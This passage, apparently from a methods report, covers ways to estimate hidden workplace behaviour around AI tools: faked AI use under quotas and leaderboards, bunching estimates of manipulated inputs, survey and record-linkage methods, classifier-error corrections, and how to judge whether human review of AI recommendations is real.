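| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about 1% to 15% |

These results are stronger evidence of faking than the 31%. People who wanted a wedding speech would still have asked for one under the lower quota, so most of the 26 queries that disappeared were probably made only to meet the quota. The sales result also suggests the lost queries had little value, though it comes from just over 500 employees in eight branches. The data don't show whether sales rose because staff had more time or because they used the assistant better.

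The estimate covers only the second hundred queries. Under the lower quota, 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task, and 11% of active employee-months had exactly 100 queries. Some of these queries were probably filler to meet the remaining quota. Gong and colleagues can't estimate how many, because the company introduced the original quota in every branch at once.

The small overall change in work-related queries combines two larger, opposite changes. Work-related queries fell by about 20 a month among employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota, and rose by about 14 among everyone else. The drop suggests that people who aimed for the quota had padded their totals with plausible work questions, which a classifier can't distinguish from real ones. However, employees selected for having had a busy month tend to send fewer queries later,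 whatever the quota. Some of the suspected padding may also have been useful.

The insurer could run a cleaner version of this test. If it required handlers to open a minimum number of recommendations, it could lower the minimum for a random half of its teams and see which kinds of consultation disappeared.

### Leaderboards

Some companies encourage AI use by ranking employees instead of setting a quota. In 2026 a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by tokens, the small units of text that an AI model processes. It covered more than 85,000 employees and recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The creator took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

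Amazon employees reportedly ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon closed the ranking in May and said it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Some employees told 404 Media they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

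These reports show that people fake AI use at large companies, but not how common it is. The employees chose to talk to journalists, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues also faked use. The token totals don't measure this either, because they combine waste with real work.

A ranking is also harder to analyze than a quota because it has no fixed number at which people can stop. Gergely writes in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* that engineers at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' spending on AI and aimed slightly above the average. Their totals would cluster around a figure that differs between teams and changes every week, so an analyst would have to subtract the team's average at the time from each person's total to find the cluster.

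Amazon still tracks AI usage. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an October memo that called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity but encouraged managers to check whether their heaviest AI users had also increased their output. This check would catch someone who uses many tokens and produces nothing. It would miss a productive engineer who fakes AI use, and it could wrongly flag an engineer whose honest experiments failed.

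### Estimating altered inputs from bunching

A fixed threshold makes it possible to estimate how many inputs people have altered, even if every individual record looks plausible. Economists developed the method to study taxes, where people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins, and Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews its spread to other fields. At the insurer, the AI recommends investigating nearly every claim above $5,000, so an analyst would:

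1. count the claims in each $100 band of the loss that handlers entered;
2. leave out the bands near $5,000 and fit a smooth line or curve through the others;
3. use it to predict how many claims the omitted bands should contain;
4. subtract the predicted counts from the recorded ones.

The estimated number of altered claims is the excess on the side that handlers prefer:

excess = sum of (recorded − expected) over the bands just below the threshold

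Suppose a year's claims look like this:

| Loss entered | Expected | Recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,801–4,900 | 1,040 | 1,130 | +90 |
| $4,901–5,000 | 1,020 | 1,390 | +370 |
| $5,001–5,100 | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| $5,101–5,200 | 980 | 830 | −150 |
| $5,201–5,300 | 960 | 880 | −80 |
| $5,301–5,400 | 940 | 910 | −30 |

The excess is 460 claims, and the same number are missing above the threshold. In real data the two would rarely match exactly, but a large difference would suggest that the line is wrong or that some claims came from further away. The two bands below the threshold contain 2,520 claims. Chance variation in a count of that size is about 50 (its square root), so it can't explain an excess of 460.

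The 460 claims are 0.08% of the insurer's 600,000, but 12% of those that should have been entered between $5,001 and $5,400. They are also 18% of the claims entered in the two bands below the threshold. The other 82% were entered honestly, so the director can't accuse a handler because of one $4,950 claim.

Some of the excess may have an innocent explanation. Customers who guess the value of a loss tend to choose round numbers such as $5,000. The insurer can check for a similar excess at $4,000, where the AI's recommendation doesn't change, or at $5,000 in the year before the AI went live. If that excess is 150, the estimate falls to about 310. A repair shop might also keep its bills below $5,000 because it has noticed that smaller claims are paid sooner. Someone has to compare the figures with the invoices to find out whether handlers changed them. If handlers altered all 460, a random sample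 of 200 files from the two lower bands should contain about 36 altered ones.

The result also depends on the fitted line. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) showed that researchers cannot infer how strongly people respond to a tax from the amount of bunching unless they assume something about how incomes would otherwise be distributed. The insurer has an easier question but still has to assume that true losses don't cluster just below $5,000. Observing the same people repeatedly can cause a different error. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities, partly because one year's figure depends on the last. Monthly query totals have the same problem because each month's total also depends on the last.

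Bunching can't detect altered values that land far from the threshold, such as a $9,000 loss entered as $3,000. It also can't detect changes to inputs that aren't numbers. For example, a handler who records a theft as accidental damage creates no excess of claims at $5,000.

Near a threshold, though, manipulation can be very common. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers in New York inflated about 40% of the high school exit exam scores near the pass marks. Schools graded these exams themselves. The inflation disappeared after a series of reforms, according to the final version of the study, so it was not a natural feature of the scores.

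### Poverty scores in Colombia

Local officials in Colombia altered the answers behind a score that decided who received benefits. The score came from a fixed formula, not AI, but like the insurer's handlers, the officials wanted a result that the true inputs would not give. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analyzed records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and the formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance.

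The central government gave local officials the formula sometime after July 1997. Before then, the scores had no clear break at 47. From 1998 on, the number of families dropped abruptly just above that score, and the drop grew over time.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Nearly all the results showed the same break at 47, so in most places people had changed the answers rather than the final score. They then searched for families in the same town and month with almost identical answers. One town had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods in a single day. Its records gave all of them a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, the search flagged about 415,000 people, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of respondents in a national household survey from 1993.

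The 1999 recession, which could have pushed many families below the threshold, doesn't explain the break at 47. Household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no such break. The formula wasn't responsible either, since a simulation of its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers gave a smooth distribution. The researchers also found no sign that officials had begun interviewing in poorer neighborhoods.

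They estimated that roughly three million people had their scores changed. Even if all 415,000 people with copied answers were among them, copying would account for only about 14% of those people. An insurer that searched only for repeated text would likewise miss handlers who make up a plausible new figure for each claim.

The scores alone can't show whether families, interviewers or officials changed the answers. The break was larger in towns with more closely contested mayoral elections, which points to politicians looking for votes but doesn't rule out families or interviewers.

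### Loan officers who tried again

A European bank kept the intermediate versions that were missing in Colombia. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 of its consumer loan applications from 2008 to 2010. Loan officers entered each customer's details, and a formula gave a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Officers could not override a refusal, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses depended on the amount and terms of their lending, not on whether customers repaid.

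The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt at each application, but a risk-management system that officers generally didn't know about had stored all 442,255 attempts. In one case, a customer with debts of €23,000 wanted to borrow €4,000, and the rating was one step too low for approval. The officer lowered the recorded debts to €10,000 and raised the recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, so the officer went back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

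Few files are as clear as that one, so Berg and colleagues looked at which initial ratings led to extra attempts. Until the end of 2008, the worst acceptable rating was 14. Applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, while those first rated 15, which just failed, averaged 3.23. In January 2009 the bank tightened the limit to 11, and the jump then appeared at the new limit, from an average of 1.93 attempts at 11 to 2.76 at 12.

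Officers may have been correcting honest mistakes, which people look for more carefully after a refusal. The researchers therefore checked which customers failed to repay within a year:

| Loans granted at the worst acceptable rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 14, before January 2009 | 7.1% defaulted | 12.2% defaulted |
| Rating 11, from January 2009 | 7.8% defaulted | 10.1% defaulted |

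If the extra attempts had only made the details more accurate, these customers should have repaid as often as others with the same rating. At better ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference to repayment. Defaults were also more common when officers spent less time on each attempt and when they had lowered the figures entered for a customer's debts or costs, which is easier than inventing income that has to be documented.

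This is strong evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't prove that every extra attempt was dishonest. An officer who rechecks only refused applications will correct the mistakes that hurt customers and leave the ones that help them. That could raise the default rate a little even if the officer never lies. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), concluded that manipulation was widespread among officers and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

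If the insurer's director connects the AI to the payment system to stop silent overrides, handlers who can no longer depart from a recommendation may change the inputs instead, as the bank's experience suggests.

The insurer should save every version of the claim form, with the time of each change. Suppose handlers lower the loss on 3% of claims in general, but on 6% of the 3,500 claims they first entered at $5,001 to $5,400. The extra 3% is about 105 claims. If the estimate from bunching is 460 altered claims, handlers probably entered a false figure from the start on most of the others, and an edit history would not show those.

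## Comparing and combining the estimates

An insurer that uses several of these methods may get very different figures for the same act. Sehgal and colleagues' study of Prolific workers is a good test of how to handle this because it measured one behavior in three ways, although that behavior was hidden use of AI rather than hidden refusal.

In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 workers in the US, the UK and Canada. A random fifth of them answered yes or no to the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study". The rest answered a double list that included the same statement.

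| Method | Who | Share who had ever used AI on a study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 workers | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| Double list | 1,996 workers | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 68.4% | about 64% to 73% |

The two survey figures differ by 2.9 points, well within the margin of error. Anyone with only the survey would probably conclude that workers had little to hide and that about one in eight had used AI.

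The donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly, so their 68.4% rate doesn't apply to all workers. In a follow-up with 500 of the survey's respondents, 63.4% were weekly users. If the donors were typical of weekly users, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the share of all workers who had done so would be 0.634 × 0.684, or 43%. Any use by the other workers would raise that share, which is already three times the list estimate.

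### Were the donors unusual?

The donors came from a pool of 2,884 eligible weekly users. Of these, 767 donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study, and 408 later supplied usable Prolific records. About 279 of the 408 had used AI on a study. The rate among all 2,884 could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 2,476 had done so, to 96%, if all of them had. Without further assumptions, donor selection could explain the whole gap.

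Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, narrowed such ranges for the early months of COVID-19, when mostly people with symptoms got tested. His method asks how strongly the condition affects a person's odds of entering the tested group. Let γ be the share of donors who had used AI, τ the share of the pool who donated, and κ the odds of donating for people who had used AI divided by the odds for people who hadn't. If the records contain no errors,

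rate in the pool = γ × [1 + (κ − 1)τ(1 − γ)]/[κ(1 − γ) + γ]

| κ | Rate among weekly users | Minimum share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (donors typical) | 68% | 43% |
| 2 | 54% | 34% |
| 5 | 36% | 23% |
| 12 | 23% | 14% |

Matching the list estimate would require about 43% of the people who had used AI to have donated, compared with 6% of those who hadn't. That is hard to believe, since the AI users had more to lose. But the invitation to share Prolific records didn't mention the earlier donation, so many workers may not have realized that anyone would link the two.

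Some selection is still likely. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users who donated their chats had used chatbots longer and disclosed more to them than users who didn't donate. Sehgal and colleagues found almost no difference in ChatGPT use between people who shared their Prolific records and those who declined, but this comparison covers only the last step, when the sample fell from 767 people to 425. The larger loss came earlier, when it fell from 2,884 to 767. The donors were also younger than the survey's respondents and had submitted about 1,750 studies each, which gave them far more occasions to use AI than a respondent with 200 submissions would have had.

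### What workers forgot or didn't count

The 10% of donors who used AI most accounted for 78% of the affected submissions. The other donors who had used it averaged only six or seven affected submissions each, out of roughly 1,750, and some were more than three years old, so donors could easily forget them.

People remember their AI use poorly even when they have no reason to hide it. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used chatbots and then donated their chats. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Naming their most frequent use is harder than recalling whether they have ever done something, so the result supports the memory explanation only indirectly.

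The Prolific figures also fit the idea that people answer according to their habits. Of the donors, 13.5% had used AI on at least 2% of their submissions. If that rate applied to all weekly users, such people would make up about 9% of workers, not far below the 11.3% who admitted using AI. The similarity could be a coincidence.

Wording may also matter. Sehgal and colleagues counted a submission if ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer, and 40% of the affected submissions contained a single exchange. A worker who looked up one fact and answered thirty other questions herself may not think that ChatGPT helped her "complete" the study. But the survey asked about every AI tool, while the histories covered only ChatGPT. About three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, so this difference should have raised the survey figure.

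### Did the list experiment fail?

Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the upper end of the list estimate's interval is 18.7%. Random clicking can't explain it either, because it would raise a low estimate. A ceiling effect could have lowered the estimate by at most about 5 points, because only about 5% of people counted all three harmless statements on the short lists. Both lists also passed Blair and Imai's test for design effects.

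If 43% is right, about two thirds of the workers who had used AI left it out of their count. We can't tell from the counts whether they lied, forgot, or thought their use didn't qualify.

### How classifier errors add up

The 68.4% estimate also has errors. A language model labeled submissions by whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, based on the chats that workers had while a study was open. When the lead author labeled 100 of these submissions by hand, his labels differed from the model's on 12.

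This hardly affects the share of submissions. The model had to classify only the 12,564 submissions during which a worker had messaged ChatGPT, and it flagged 7,100 of them. The true share of submissions would be about 0.8% instead of 1.0% if all 12 disagreements were false positives, and about 1.2% if all were false negatives.

The share of *workers* is much more sensitive to errors, because a single false positive counts someone as having used AI. If the model could wrongly flag any of a worker's 1,750 submissions, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 83% of workers who hadn't used AI at least one false flag. Only submissions with an overlapping chat carried this risk, and 83 of the 408 workers had none. However, errors are more common among the overlapping submissions. If the 12 disagreements were evenly split, the model wrongly flagged roughly 14% of the overlapping submissions in which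 ChatGPT had not helped. A worker with five such submissions would have about an even chance of a false flag.

Some of the 279 workers may therefore never have used AI on a study. Checking this would probably require reading only a few hundred of the 7,100 flagged submissions, since a reviewer could move on to the next worker after confirming one case of AI use.

No single explanation seems sufficient. Even if a quarter of the 279 were false positives and people who had used AI had twice the odds of donating, the share of all workers would still be at least 23%, above the top of the list's interval. Forgetting and wording probably account for much of the remaining difference.

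The direct question and the list both depend on workers remembering the occasion and thinking that it counts, so both can be far too low by the same amount. Agreement between them therefore doesn't validate either one. If the insurer gets 12% from each method, the director has learned that extra privacy doesn't change what handlers say, but she still doesn't know how many silently override the AI.

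Direct questions can also undercount noncompliance by very different amounts in different groups. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use in survey responses, mainly copying and pasting. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. No one on Prolific admitted using AI, while 38.8% on Mechanical Turk did. Nobody knows who had used it, but a correction based on one platform would be wrong for the other.

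### Correcting for known errors

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a method catches, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. An analyst who knows both can calculate

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose software flags 10% of the insurer's claims as possible silent overrides, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. This is the same general formula used for randomized response, with the software's error rates in place of the die's probabilities.

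Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below

(1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it is above. For the insurer's software, the dividing line is 20%.

The error rates are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate among *n* claims, θ the corrected rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of real cases and ordinary claims used to measure sensitivity (*se*) and specificity (*sp*), then

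standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁]/(se + sp − 1)

If the software screens 10,000 claims and is checked against 100 real cases and 200 ordinary claims, the standard error is 2.0 points. Checking 1,000 real cases instead of 100 would barely change it, but checking 2,000 ordinary claims instead of 200 would reduce it to 0.8 points. When an act is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the software flags ordinary claims. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to check.

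Even a good classifier may not be accurate enough to estimate the rate of very rare acts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's specificity at 96.8%, from three errors in 94 cases, and had to treat any observed rate below 3.2% as zero. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reanalyzed an antibody survey in Santa Clara in which 1.5% of people tested positive. Because the test's specificity was estimated from only 371 samples, nearly every method gave an interval that included zero. If silent overrides occur on about 1% of claims, the insurer should have people read the flagged files instead of relying on the formula.

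The correction also fails when the error rates come from the wrong group. Suppose 10% of claims in both of the insurer's offices are silent overrides, but the software's specificity is 95% in the north and 90% in the south, where the files are messier. An analyst who used the northern error rates for both offices would estimate 10% in the north and 16% in the south. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse a comparison. In a test on biology questions, it led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which of two language models was more accurate. The error grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 approaches zero.

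Error rates estimated from staged cases may be unreliable for the same reason. In a pilot, Xu and Malkin told 88 students whether to use AI, hoping to train a detector on the results, but the students behaved too differently from real online participants for this to work.

In a small firm, the standard error needs one more adjustment. The usual correction for sampling from a small workforce shrinks it to zero once the firm has covered everyone. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* that this is too optimistic, because classification errors remain. With the error rates above and 10% of people flagged, the standard error is still 1.0 point after the firm has covered all 1,000 employees. For a sample of 500, it is 1.6 points, but the usual correction gives 1.3.

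### Joining a direct question and a list

People who openly admit an act don't need a list experiment. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, therefore ask everyone both ways and use the lists only for those who say "no". If *y* is the share who say "yes" directly, then

estimate = y + (1 − y) × (mean count on the long list − mean count on the short list, among those who said "no")

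Suppose 12% of 1,000 handlers admit a silent override. Among the others, the average count is 1.47 on the long list and 1.40 on the short one. The estimate is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.07, or 18%.

Combining the estimates improves precision more when more people admit the act. In the group that Aronow and colleagues asked the direct question first, the variance fell by 54% to 67% on topics where around half or more said "yes", but by only about 15% where one in ten did. In the insurer's example, the standard error falls from 5.7 points to 5.4, which hardly justifies the extra work.

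The method also assumes that nobody falsely says "yes". This is partly testable, because among people who say "yes" directly, the average count on the long list should be one higher than on the short list. In the group asked directly first, the difference was significantly less than one on two of five topics. In the group that saw the lists first, which list people saw changed their direct answers on two topics, by about 9 and 13 points. Aronow and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the lists and the direct question, and advise against using the method where an admission could put people in danger.

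*Improving studies of sensitive topics using prior evidence* (Lu and Traunmüller, 2026) offers a more flexible approach that doesn't require the same people to answer both ways. It starts with an estimate from the direct answers, an earlier survey or official figures, then updates it with the list results. In its simplest form, the result is an average of the two estimates, weighted toward the more precise one.

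For the Prolific survey, this average is about 12.1%, with an interval from 9.8% to 14.5%. It is more precise than either estimate alone, but it may be much further from the truth than the interval suggests. Lu and Traunmüller discuss ways to limit the influence of a biased starting estimate, but a safeguard based on disagreement between the estimates would not detect a problem here.

Outside information helps much more when it is reliable. Blair and colleagues cite a study of an anti-abortion ballot measure in which using the known vote totals reduced the variance of a list experiment's estimate by 88%. An insurer would rarely have a known total for something its staff are hiding.

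### Linking answers to records

The Prolific survey and the donated histories came from separate samples, so nobody can compare a worker's answer with that worker's own record. Asking the donors the survey question before they handed over their records would have shown how many people with a recorded use denied it. Comparisons within organizations are also hard to interpret without records to check answers against, because real differences between teams look the same as differences in how people answer. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) compared eleven teams at a software organization using only self-reports, and one team had filled in a different form.

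The insurer could ask all 1,200 handlers directly and have an outside analyst examine the complete records of a random 300. Suppose 28% of the 300 have silently overridden the AI, 15% of them admitted it, and 14% of the other 900 say they have done it. An estimator that Fiedler recommends for weak classifiers, PPI++, combines these figures:

estimate = rate in the checked records + λ × (share of "yes" answers among the others − share among those checked)

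The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance. If nobody falsely admits the act, λ is about 0.64 here, and the estimate is 0.28 + 0.64 × (0.14 − 0.15), or 27.4%. The 300 checked records correct the survey's bias. Adding the survey barely changes the estimate, but it cuts the variance by about a third compared with using the records alone.

The 300 must be a random sample. If the insurer linked only volunteers, the sample would have the same problem as the donated histories. Handlers must also know about the link before they answer, which may make some of them less honest. Hard garbling can help, because the analyst needs only group totals. Suppose the software flips 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and 52% of the handlers whose records show a silent override are recorded as answering "yes". Then (0.52 − 0.20)/0.80, or 40%, of them actually answered "yes".

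### When the error rates are unknown

If the insurer can't check any records, it can still calculate a range for the rate. Suppose the software flags 10% of claims, and the analyst believes only that sensitivity is between 60% and 90% and specificity is between 93% and 97%. The lowest possible rate is 0.03/0.83, or 3.6%, and the highest is 0.07/0.57, or 12.3%. From that range, a director can at least see that the problem is neither negligible nor universal.

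The human readers who check a classifier also make mistakes, so even a careful check gives only ranges for sensitivity and specificity. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the two are then linked, so an analyst who varies them separately gets a wider range than necessary. For list experiments, *Relaxing the No Liars Assumption in List Experiment Analyses* (Li, 2019) gives bounds that allow some people to lie about the sensitive statement. These bounds tend to be narrower when all the statements on a list belong to the same category.

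### Choosing a method

The table gives the number of answers each survey method needs for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, assuming the true rate is 20% and everyone follows the instructions. These numbers leave out the small correction for sampling a large part of a workforce.

| Method | Acts it can detect | Main error | Usual direction of bias | Sample needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
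| Direct question | Any that people remember | Denial and forgetting | Too low under a strict mandate | 250 people | Low |
| Forced response | Any that people remember | Refusal to give a forced "yes" | Too low | 730 people | Low |
| Crosswise model | Any that people remember | Random answers | Too high for rare acts | 650 people | Low |
| Hard garbling | Any that people remember | Forgetting and distrust of the software | Probably too low | 310 people if blocked, 550 if not | Medium |
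| Double list | Any that people remember | Sampling error and careless answers | Too high for rare acts, too low if people forget | 1,450 people | Medium |
| Linked records | Silent override and bypass | Failed links and unrecorded actions | Either | 9,500 decisions for a margin of 0.2 points at a rate of 1% | High at first, then low |
| Bunching and repetition | Input manipulation and faked use | A wrong baseline | Either | Thousands of records | Low if the records exist |
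| Planted test cases | Unexamined approval and some silent overrides | Reviewers recognizing the test | Too low | 250 cases, more if reviewers see several each | High |

A firm with 1,000 employees using the AI should start with what it already has:

1. Agree with staff representatives on the act to count and on how to protect people.
2. Link the existing records. Have someone read every apparent silent override and several hundred ordinary decisions.
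3. Ask everyone about each act directly, through an outside team. If 600 people answer and 20% say "yes", the margin of error is about 2 points, not counting bias.
4. If staff seem afraid to answer, give a random half the direct question and the other half blocked hard garbling. With 300 people in each half, the firm could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points.
5. Add planted test cases if the main worry is that people approve recommendations without checking them.

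It should skip the list experiment, which would have a margin of about 8 points even if all 600 people answered a double list.

A firm of 20,000 should follow the same order but try everything at one site first. It will have too many flagged decisions to read, so it will need to use a classifier and measure its error rates separately at each major site. If 12,000 people answer the survey, the firm can give 3,000 the direct question, 3,000 hard garbling and 6,000 a double list, with margins of error of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points respectively. It should spend any remaining money on checking the records of several hundred randomly chosen employees, because people can't report what they have forgotten, even in a larger survey.

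If the corrected figures still disagree, either firm should report them separately and state the act measured, the people covered, the period and the denominator for each. Averaging the Prolific estimates of 14% and 43% would give 28.5%, which none of the methods supports.

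## Judging whether human oversight is real

A count of overrides shows how often people depart from an AI system, but not whether they do so when the AI is wrong. Organizations have people review an AI's recommendations mainly to catch mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when it creates a risk. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a handler who silently corrects twenty bad recommendations provides better oversight than one who approves 500 correct ones without reading them, because only the corrections prevent harm.

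Gaube and colleagues also distinguish *real-time* oversight, in which someone stops or changes a single output, from *systemic* oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and retrains or redesigns the system. Silent overrides provide real-time oversight but damage systemic oversight. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to analyze their overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve the system, but companies can't analyze overrides that nobody recorded.

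*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognize a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. The insurer's handlers clearly have the power, since they can press the override button or pay a different amount, but the other three conditions are harder to see in a log.

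### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use these systems must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

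These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. The insurer's AI is probably not on the list, which covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not settling theft or burst-pipe claims.

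The UK's rules, already in force, cover significant decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing, which probably includes refusing an insurance claim. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since February 5, 2026, people affected by such a decision have had the right to learn about it, respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the result. An organization therefore has fewer duties if it can describe its reviewers as meaningfully involved, which gives it a reason not to look too closely at what they do.

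*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that most employers thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice it was making them. In its case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before clicking a button to reject them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

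The test therefore applies to each person affected, so an average can't satisfy it. Suppose the insurer's AI recommends refusing 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and handlers override it 200 times, but only when it recommends paying. The overall override rate is 2%, but the rate is zero for people whose claims the AI recommended refusing. The insurer should report the two rates separately.

The details may still change. From March 31 to May 29, the ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's November 13 report on online advertising, still described the final guidance as forthcoming.

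The EU's GDPR already has a similar rule, and the penalties can be large. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August for automatically suspending drivers' accounts without adequate human review. The case concerned practices from 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

Neither the AI Act nor the UK law sets a minimum override rate, so an organization has to work out for itself what rate to expect if its reviewers are doing their job.

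### Three explanations for a low override rate

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of good recommendations that they wrongly override, then

expected override rate = ec + (1 − e)w

Suppose that in a new sample of 10,000 claims, handlers opened every recommendation in time and the AI was wrong on 800. If a careful handler catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of good advice, the expected override rate is 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.01, or 5.7%. That is 572 overrides, 480 of them right and 92 wrong, but the handlers recorded only 200.

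One possible explanation is *justified agreement*, meaning the AI is better than the insurer thought. Careful handlers would produce 200 overrides if the AI were wrong on only about 170 claims. Another is *unexamined approval*, often called rubber-stamping. If the AI was wrong on 800 claims and the 200 recorded overrides are the only ones, handlers caught at most a quarter of its errors. The last is *silent override*, in which handlers override the AI without recording it. If linked records reveal another 350 of these overrides, the total is 550, about what careful handlers would produce.

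| Explanation | AI errors | Recorded overrides | Silent overrides | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified agreement | 170 | 200 | 0 | About 70 |
| Unexamined approval | 800 | 200 | 0 | At least 600 |
| Silent override | 800 | 200 | 350 | At least 250 |

The log looks the same in all three cases, but the director should respond differently to each. In the first, she doesn't need to do anything. In the second, she should find out why handlers aren't checking, and in the third, why they are hiding good work.

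Real workforces will mix the three. A total of 550 overrides also doesn't prove that handlers overrode the right claims, because overriding 550 claims at random would fix only about 44 errors. Someone has to read a sample of both recorded and silent overrides to see how many were correct.

### Finding the AI's error rate

To tell justified agreement from the other two, the insurer needs an estimate of *e* that doesn't depend on its handlers' clicks. It can get one by asking experienced handlers to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) points out that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. An auditor who sees the recommendation first may approve the same mistakes the handlers did.

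Suppose the auditors re-decide 500 claims and find the AI wrong on 40. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 10.4%. At those rates, careful handlers should make between about 430 and 710 overrides per 10,000 claims. The 200 recorded are fewer than even the low end of that range, so justified agreement is an unlikely explanation, provided that careful handlers catch about 60% of errors.

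The error rate should cover the recommendations that handlers finally acted on, because some oversight happens before the final recommendation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software. Besides reviewing the result, the developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned with it and watched it work. A handler who notices a missing invoice and adds it before asking for a recommendation has likewise prevented a mistake without overriding anything.

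### What the insurer loses by not knowing

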